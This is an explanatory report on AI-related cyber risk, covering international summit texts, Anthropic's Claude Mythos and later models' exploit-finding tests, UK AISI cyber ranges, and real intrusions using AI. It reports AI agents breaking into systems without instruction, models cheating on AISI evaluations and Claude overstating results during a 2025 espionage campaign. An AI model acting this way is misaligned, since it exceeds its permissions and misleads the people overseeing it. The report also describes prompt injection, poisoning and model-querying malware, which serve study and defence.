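# Cybersecurity Risks from Advanced AI and How National Leaders Have Framed Protection in International Forums

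## What leaders mean by AI cyber risk, and what their meetings can decide

AI cyber risk is the danger that people will use AI to break into computers, that AI systems will break into computers without being asked, or that attackers will target the AI systems themselves. Security specialists have worked on parts of this problem for years. It became a matter for heads of government in 2026, after frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), including Claude Mythos from the US developer Anthropic, proved able to find and exploit flaws in widely used software.

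Leaders have often discussed AI cyber risk alongside two older subjects, energy security and economic security. Energy security means reliable access to enough energy at an affordable price. Economic security means protecting an economy from coercion, disruption and dangerous dependence on others. The link is easiest to see in critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would harm a whole society, such as power, water, finance and health care. An intruder who shuts down a power grid damages energy security directly. The link to economic security can exist without an intruder. If a country's banks can get their best defensive software from only one foreign company, they depend on that company and on the government that regulates it.

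### From a software flaw to a blackout

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. For example, engineers at a regional power company might log in from home through a remote-access gateway whose software, because of a programming error, skips the password check when a log-in request is written in an unusual way. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a reference page from a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, also lists configuration, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems as sources of vulnerabilities. The company could therefore buy flawless software and still make it vulnerable by setting it up badly. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards institute, is broader and includes weak security procedures.

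If an attacker finds the mistake first and the gateway's maker does not know of it, the flaw is a zero-day, meaning that no patch (a software change that removes a vulnerability) exists. If a friendly researcher finds it first, the maker writes a patch, and the flaw often gets a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, explains that the numbers give everyone a standard way to track flaws and fix them. Publication also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software, see what changed and work back to the flaw. They then write an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability.

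Meanwhile the company's staff have to test the patch, and perhaps wait for a day when they can take the gateway offline. The exposure window is the time between the first working exploit and the installation of the patch. Suppose the maker releases the patch on day 0, the first exploit appears on day 20, and the staff install the patch on day 30, so the window is 10 days. If a capable AI model lets the attacker finish the exploit on day 2, the window grows to 28 days, even though the staff work just as fast.

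Once through the gateway, the attacker is in the office network, which holds the e-mail and billing systems. The attacker then steals passwords, sets up a way back in and looks for a route to the operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as turbines, valves and switches. A criminal would probably stop at the billing system, lock it and demand money, but someone working for a hostile state might carry on and open the circuit breakers.

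AI can speed up nearly every step of this, some more than others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors, found particularly strong evidence that AI helps with the early steps of finding vulnerabilities and writing code. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system working alone found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and others that nobody had planted. Groups linked to governments have used models to analyse published vulnerabilities, which is how attackers turn a patch into an exploit.

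AI systems did less well at the later steps. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish, and they described systems that lost track of their progress and could not recover from simple errors. The nearest case was an intrusion that one AI developer reported in November 2025, in which AI did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in only at the main decisions. Events later in 2026 made this judgement about autonomy out of date. Bengio and colleagues also cautioned that success at finding flaws in source code did not reliably carry over to systems whose code the attacker cannot see. This caution matters more for power companies, because makers of industrial equipment seldom publish their code.

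The power company can use the same models to find the flaw in its gateway before anyone else does. The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more at equal effort, and Bengio and colleagues left that question open for AI. They thought the answer would depend partly on policies about model access, research funding and standards. They also noted that defenders are at a disadvantage because a grid operator needs some assurance that an AI tool is reliable before relying on it, and no standard method for giving that assurance existed, while an attacker can use whatever works. They could not establish that AI had made attacks more frequent or more severe overall, since better detection would also raise the counts.

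### Three dangers under one name

Speeches about AI and cybersecurity tend to run three dangers together, and a remedy for one may do little for the others.

The most familiar AI cyber risk is misuse, in which a person or state decides to attack and uses AI to do it. Police can arrest the attacker, or other governments can try to deter them, and the AI's developer can refuse to serve known criminals. But a request to find security flaws in software looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or the software's owner, so refusing all such requests also denies help to people who want to fix the flaws.

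AI agents can also break into computer systems without being told to. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. Suppose a user asks an agent to collect figures from a website, the site blocks it, and the agent gets in through a flaw in the log-in page. This is a case of loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot readily stop. Because nobody intended an attack, sanctions and arrests are of little use. Protection has to come from the developer and the operator, through pre-deployment evaluation (testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release), limits on what the agent can reach, and monitoring. This risk was hypothetical for most of the period in which leaders met about AI, but it became real in 2026.

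Then there are attacks on AI systems themselves. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and partner agencies from 18 other countries described these in *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025). They distinguished:

- poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training data or the model's parameters to change its answers;
- extraction, in which an attacker recovers confidential data, such as the training data or the parameters, from the system;
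- evasion, in which an attacker manipulates the inputs so that the system malfunctions.

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model on their own computers, beyond the developer's safeguards. Manipulated inputs are a particular problem for agents. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read, and the model may follow them as though they came from its user. ANSSI and its partners considered this especially dangerous where an AI system is connected to industrial equipment, because the consequences are then physical.

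*Beyond Predictable Paths* contrasts the large academic literature on such attacks with the relatively few documented incidents. Attackers still prefer cheaper and more dependable methods, such as phishing (messages that trick people into giving up their passwords), stolen log-ins and tampering with a supplier's software.

One of these dangers can lead to another, and some are hard to tell apart. A stolen model can become a tool for misuse. To the victim, an agent following an attacker's hidden instructions can look just like one that went wrong on its own, and investigators may have to search the logs to tell which it was. The difference matters a great deal to a government because the first case is a hostile act and the second is closer to a product failure.

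### What a meeting can bind a state to do

Most international texts on AI cyber risk have no legal force. The most common type is the leaders' statement, which heads of government agree at a summit and which binds them only politically. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) whose meetings the European Union also attends, has no founding treaty and no court. A member that ignores what it agreed to faces complaints from the others and some embarrassment. Leaders' statements have practical effects indirectly, because they give ministers a mandate to work on something, officials can cite them when they ask for money, and parliaments may later write parts of them into law. Every government has to accept the wording, so the statements tend to be vague about points of disagreement or leave them out.

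A chair's statement is weaker than an agreed text because the host issues it in its own name and it commits nobody else. Hosts often issue one because the participants could not agree on a common text, but it can also accompany an agreed text. At the first AI summit, in 2023, the UK published its own *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) alongside the declaration that the countries had accepted. Press reports often confuse chair's statements with agreed texts.

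An open declaration is one that others may join after its launch. New Zealand joined the declaration from that 2023 summit in October 2024, almost a year after its launch. Some open declarations accept companies and civil society as well as states, including the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which the Paris Peace Forum hosts. Signing creates no legal duty. When the EU prepared to endorse the text of the 2025 AI summit, the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) classed the text as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument. The United Nations' norms for state behaviour in cyberspace are also voluntary.

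The UN Security Council is the exception, at least on paper, because all member states agree under Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. A decision requires a resolution with at least nine of fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Even then, a paragraph in which the Council "decides" something is generally binding, while one in which it "calls upon" states to act usually is not. A meeting where ministers speak but don't vote binds no one. The United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, both hold vetoes, so the Council cannot impose rules on either against its will.

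### The AI summits, 2023 to 2026

Before 2026, leaders dealt with frontier AI mainly at a series of summits that the UK began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summits' texts were all voluntary, and the governments that endorsed them varied widely from one text to the next.

| Text | Who joined | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, later New Zealand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
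| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and blocs | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cybersecurity was most prominent at the start. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the signatories were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". They distinguished "potential intentional misuse" from "unintended issues of control", but did not name a likely attacker or a particular victim. For protection, they promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies and safety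 tests country by country. They did not assign this work to an international body.

Six months later, the word "cyber" no longer appeared in any of the three government texts in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers at Seoul described severe risks more precisely than their predecessors had, but their examples were help with chemical or biological weapons and a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". The second example would cover an agent that breaks into systems unprompted, though the ministers did not mention break-ins. China took part in the ministers' session, according to the UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but is not among the signatories. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) likewise reported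 that China attended but was not part of the agreement.

Cybersecurity did come up in Seoul, in a text for companies. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) and promised to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect the weights of unreleased models. That addresses theft from the developers but not what someone might do with a model they have put on sale.

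The Paris summit of February 2025 turned towards investment and adoption. Its signatories wanted AI to be "safe" and "secure and trustworthy", phrases quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that do not name cybersecurity. The United States and the UK refused to sign for different reasons. The United States reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. A UK government spokesperson said that the text did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused to sign, as the British defence institute RUSI noted in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*.

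The more substantial work on cyber risk in Paris took place outside the main statement. The BBC reported that the UK signed a separate cybersecurity agreement there. This was probably the ANSSI paper, since Britain's National Cyber Security Centre co-signed it, though no US agency did. ANSSI and its partners acknowledged that AI already lowers the skill an attacker needs, but set that problem aside to focus on protecting AI systems. The Paris Peace Forum's *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2025), released at the summit, covered AI both as an accelerator of cyber threats and as an aid to defence, but it was a policy report that no government had to agree to.

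Governments regained American and British support at New Delhi by agreeing to a declaration with less substance. The text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), states that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognises "industry-led voluntary measures". It again omits the word "cyber", and it does not mention misuse or loss of control. China endorsed it, as did Russia, which had not been at Bletchley. The White House's Michael Kratsios told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) took the US endorsement as a sign that Washington might still accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation. The next summit is due in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*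 (2026).

Energy appeared in other roles in several of these texts. The ministers at Seoul listed energy security among the problems that AI might help solve, and asked developers to consider their energy use. The governments at New Delhi were concerned with AI's growing demand for power. Neither group treated AI as a threat to the energy supply in its text. The cyber agencies in Paris came closer to doing so when they warned about AI systems that can act on industrial equipment.

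## Claude Mythos and the tests of AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws

On 7 April 2026, about two months after the New Delhi summit, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company gave Mythos first to organisations that maintain important software. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that some of the news had already leaked in a draft exposed by a misconfigured publishing system. In that draft, Anthropic predicted models able to exploit vulnerabilities "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders".

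Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. Since then, a UK government institute and several other groups have tested Mythos and its rivals, and their results support some of Anthropic's claims better than others.

### What Mythos found

Anthropic reported that within a few weeks Mythos had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. Most had no patch yet, so the company could describe only a few. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used to run firewalls. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. FFmpeg, a video-processing library that many programs use, had a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most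 of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the computer.

A flaw's age is a poor guide to its danger. In the company's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) judged that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Mythos also found a flaw in the software that keeps customers apart on shared cloud computers, but could not build a working exploit for it. The Linux result is more worrying because Mythos did build a working exploit there.

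People set up the computer and wrote the first instruction, and Mythos then found almost all of the flaws without further help. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it one evening for a way to take over a program remotely and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. A company's anecdote about its own staff is weak evidence, but the research organisation RAND has studied the same question with human participants. In 2025, its participants struggled with the harder hacking exercises, even with eight hours and the best chatbots available that August. People with no security expertise can now solve all of those exercises in under an hour if they can install Anthropic's coding agent, according to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*.

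Mythos improved most on earlier models in writing exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos, it succeeded 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines damage, so a real attacker would have needed a further flaw to get past it. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) named this skill as one of the main reasons for the restricted release. They gave models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos achieved full control, meaning that it could run any code, with 21 of them, and the next best model did so with 2. On a set of 898 flaws, with two hours for each, Mythos succeeded with 157 and Opus 4.6 with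 15.

Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically to find or exploit software flaws. Carlini and colleagues attributed these abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, any developer that builds a better programming assistant will also build a better hacking tool, even if it doesn't intend to.

### How a model searches for a flaw and helps to fix it

Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code on a computer cut off from the internet. Mythos first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only lists fixed values would get a 1, and a file that handles data from the internet or checks who is logging in might get a 5. The researchers then started many copies of Mythos, each on a different file, beginning with the highest-rated files.

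Each copy of the model reads its file, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to check. Usually it revises the guess and tries again. It then reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with steps for reproducing it. Another copy reads the report and judges whether the flaw is real and important enough to pass on.

Memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, are the easiest flaws to confirm. A standard tool detects these errors whenever they occur, which keeps the model from reporting ones that don't exist. Anthropic focused on memory errors partly for this reason. The tool would not detect the skipped password check in the earlier example of the power company's gateway, because the program would be running exactly as written. Anthropic's low rate of false reports therefore may not hold for every kind of flaw.

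A model can also draft the patch. It then runs the changed program with the input that triggered the flaw, and runs the program's ordinary tests to see whether the change has broken anything else. A patch can pass these checks and still leave the underlying mistake in place, for example by blocking only that one input. Carlini and colleagues recommended models for "initial patch proposals", and the software's maintainers still have to decide whether to accept them.

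This human work is slow. Anthropic hired security professionals to check reports before sending them to maintainers, so that maintainers wouldn't be overwhelmed with bad ones. In 198 reviewed reports, the professionals' severity ratings matched the model's exactly 89% of the time and were within one level 98% of the time. But by 7 April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos found.

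That share has presumably risen since, because the search was only weeks old and Anthropic's policy is to publish details of a flaw within 135 days of reporting it. The number of known flaws has also grown. By 2 June, the company's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That figure does not show how many of the flaws have been patched.

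### Why selected defenders went first

Anthropic shared Mythos through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

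The company expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and some of them might be less careful. A head start would let defenders fix the most important software before that happened. Carlini and colleagues compared the situation with the arrival of fuzzers, tools that feed a program millions of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security specialists had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expected language models to also favour defenders in the long run, but were less confident about the period before that, when attackers might gain more if developers released their models carelessly.

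Only organisations that Anthropic chose got the head start. Everyone else had to use weaker public models, though Carlini and colleagues thought many companies could find hundreds of flaws with those. Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in June. In October it replaced the arrangement with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for, and the original partners moved to one called Specialized Access. The United States government has also become involved in who may use such models, issuing an order restricting Anthropic's.

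### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has used two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag task, in which the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. Mythos completed 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

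A real attack involves many such steps in sequence, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write. Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

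A second range, Cooling Tower, also includes operational technology. Mythos at first failed to complete it because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the result showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI reported in May that a later version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, built with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no route planted for the attacker to find, and its security follows many of the practices that experts recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took over the network in every run they completed.

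| Simulated network | Model | Published | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
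| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

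AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results measure what the models can do without them. A member of the public who asked the released version to attack a company would run into those safeguards. The results are a better guide to what someone could do after stealing the model's weights, or what a government could do with an unrestricted version.

### How fast the models are improving

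AISI measures progress with a time horizon. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. At the faster rate, the tasks the best models can manage become almost six times as long in a year, rather than almost three times. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend.

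Other groups found roughly similar rates. Results from METR, a research non-profit, imply a doubling every 4.2 months for software engineering in general. Lyptus Research estimated a doubling every 5.7 months on hacking tasks for models released since 2024, according to the summary in agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*.

These numbers are imprecise, partly because AISI had timed human experts on only about a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and Mythos solved all six every time, so the test could not measure its limit. AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep old and new models comparable. This understates what the newest models can do, and a determined attacker would not stop at that cap. When Lyptus Research let GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model, retry the tasks it had failed with 10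 million tokens, the length of task at which it succeeded half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor their customers, block requests and withdraw a model, because the models run on computers they control. None of this works for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Users can remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot recall it. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is therefore roughly how long defenders have before everyone can get the same abilities without restrictions.

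Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier has shrunk. In AISI's tests, those from the first nine months of 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months. The strongest open-weight model then was GLM-5.2, released in June by China's Zhipu. It matched a closed model from February on single tasks and one from the previous November on the simulated networks. An attempt of 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with either of those closed models. The same attempt cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model that was somewhat weaker.

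Later that month Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, moved ahead of GLM-5.2. AISI tested it jointly with CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, and they reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones on average, while the strongest US models averaged 28.5. It took over the whole network once in 10 attempts. It was much weaker at exploits and achieved full control with none of the 41 Chrome flaws, while the strongest models did so with about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

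The weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became public in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new and better protected ranges. Neither completed AISI's hardest range. AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight models and the frontier had broadly held. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so if a lag of 4 to 7 months persists, anyone will be able to download a model of similar skill between about March and June 2027. This is an extrapolation, and AISI has warned that past gaps may not predict how quickly open-weight models will match the latest advances.

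### Doubts about the results

The most serious objection is that AISI's first test networks had no security team defending them, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Zero Energy removes part of this objection because the network was well protected and had no planted route. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

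The security company Irregular, in cooperation with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra under more realistic conditions, using current commercial software and devices with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model met 86 of 226 objectives, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database and a common browser. It met none of the objectives in the hardest category and did not break into any fully hardened target. Attackers need evasion much more when facing a security team than in an undefended test network, and GPT-6 Astra was no better at it than GPT-5.6 Sol, with success rates of 52% and 51% respectively.

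This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own rating. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if the model can produce working zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and AISI said that Zero Energy supported it for both Astra models. OpenAI's experts had also seen GPT-6 Astra develop an exploit against a hardened operating system within 12 hours, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The disagreement may partly be about what counts as hardened. The tests are strong evidence that these models can take over a carefully configured network that nobody is watching, but they do not yet show that the models can take over one with an alert security team. Evidence on that may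 have to come from real intrusions.

False alarms worried the people who maintain software, because someone has to read every report. The most discouraging case is curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Mythos reported five flaws in it, of which one was real but minor and four were not flaws, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the AI research organisation Epoch AI. But curl's developers had already run several AI scanners on the code, so there was probably little left to find, and when real flaws are scarce, even a careful search will produce more false alarms than real flaws. The curl maintainers said there were few false alarms, and the internet company Cloudflare had the same experience. Mythos can often write an exploit for a suspected flaw, and a working exploit is good evidence that the flaw is real.

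Curl is also the best evidence that cheaper models could have done much the same. Its lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that Mythos found flaws any better than earlier tools. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, though, and a test by the US contractor Booz Allen shows how big the difference can be. It gave nine frontier models a flaw its testers had planted, and all of them scored near the maximum. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reported that all nine scored zero on a genuine, unseen flaw in a large software library. One such flaw is a small sample, and Irregular's results show that at least one newer model finds real zero-days. Still, Booz Allen's result is a good reason to trust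 tests with planted flaws less.

Epoch AI dealt with this objection by assessing exploit writing separately from finding flaws. It combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit writing, and found Mythos about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Progress in finding flaws was harder to judge. At 21 large organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This rise may not show that Mythos is better at searching, because Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in free searching, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI considered the advance in exploits clear and the advance in discovery uncertain, which seems right for Mythos. The uncertainty should not reassure defenders much, because if older and cheaper models were already good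 at finding flaws, attackers could have been using them for some time.

Cost figures can understate or overstate how much it takes to find a flaw. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search of a thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings. *The falling cost of a hack*, by the security company Xint, reports that public models could not find a certain critical browser flaw in May, but found it for $43 in July and for about $4 in September. Xint knew that there was a flaw to find, whereas a real attacker would also have to pay for searches that find nothing. Xint also sells AI security testing, so it gains from alarming numbers. Still, a state or an established criminal group could easily afford even $20,000.

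AI developers have a similar interest, because a model that seems too dangerous to release also seems worth paying for. Anthropic tried to make its claims checkable by publishing digital fingerprints of reports it could not yet release. Once it releases the reports, anyone can confirm that it had them in April. Until then, as Carlini and colleagues admitted, no one can use the fingerprints to check what the reports contain.

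The independent results are more persuasive. AISI has no model to sell, and it found a similar level of skill in GPT-5.5, a competitor's product. According to the news site The Decoder, AISI took this as a sign that Mythos was not a one-off. However, in July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so they may sometimes have scored without solving the problem as the designers intended. Cheating could inflate individual scores, but it would not easily explain the working exploits and previously unknown flaws that Irregular found in real products.

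## Real intrusions carried out with AI or by AI agents

People have broken into real organisations with the help of AI models, and since at least April 2026 AI agents have also broken in without anyone telling them to. Most of what is known about these intrusions comes from the companies that make the models, because they hold the logs. Those companies have reason to play down the intrusions, and sometimes to exaggerate them.

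### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published two months later, attributes the intrusions to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labels GTG-1002. The group tried to enter the systems of about 30 organisations worldwide. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).

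Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, which would be a success rate of 10% to 20% if a handful means three to six. The company banned the accounts but did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot judge how much harm the group did.

In one campaign, AI did 80–90% of the work. Claude searched networks, tested them for flaws, collected passwords and sorted through stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The percentage is hard to interpret because searching a network takes thousands of small actions, while choosing a target takes only one. Still, the campaign shows that a few operators could pursue many targets at once.

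AI seems to have added labour and speed more than new technique. The group relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools that anyone can download. Anthropic admitted that Claude often overstated its results, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which took up some of the time they had saved. Those mistakes came from a 2025 model, though, and AISI and others have since tested much stronger models.

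Security researchers complained that the report contained almost nothing they could check. Anthropic published none of the technical indicators that companies normally include when they describe an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or fingerprints of their files, which other organisations can search for in their own records. Indicators might have been less useful than usual here, since fingerprints of widely used tools would match a lot of innocent activity, but server addresses would still have helped.

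As with Mythos, Anthropic had a commercial interest in alarming claims. But it is unlikely to have invented a report that spies used its own product and that the product made things up. It is reasonable to believe that the campaign took place, and to treat the 80–90% figure as one company's estimate.

### Criminals' use of AI in 2026

Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that Talos, the security research group of the US company Cisco, studied AI chat logs and coding sessions that some hackers had accidentally left exposed online. The logs came from computers running commercial tools, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The hackers had used these tools to write malware and hunt for vulnerabilities, and one had built a chatbot to defraud cryptocurrency users.

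Many of the novices got poor results. Cisco Talos described them using AI to "cobble together buggy malware", though it also found that AI sped up vulnerability research. Novices are probably overrepresented in the sample, since it consists of people careless enough to expose their own logs. Chat logs are also better evidence of what hackers attempted than of what they stole.

The hackers mostly used closed models, which is mildly encouraging because the developers can ban the hackers. Some services that claim to be independent of the big developers also depend on them. Google's threat intelligence group found that Xanthorox, a tool sold to criminals as a model of its own, relied on other companies' commercial models.

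Some newer malware queries an AI model while it runs. Ordinary malware carries its own instructions, which antivirus programs can be updated to recognise. HONESTCUE, which Google described in February 2026, prompts Gemini to write some of its code after reaching the victim's computer. It uses that code to download and run a second piece of malware. An antivirus program that inspects the original file will therefore not find the code that Gemini writes later. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) reported that several malware families now query models while running.

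PromptSpy, malware that the security company ESET found on Android phones, uses Gemini to keep itself open. It sends the model a description of what is on the screen, and the model returns instructions on where to tap. A fixed list of taps would fail on many phones because makers arrange their menus differently, so the malware uses Gemini to adapt to each one.

Both programs have to contact Google every time they use its model, so Google can cut them off by blocking their account. Google called HONESTCUE an experiment, and it is unclear how many victims either program has had. For now, they matter more as a sign of what malware could do with a capable model stored on the victim's own machine, where no developer could switch the model off.

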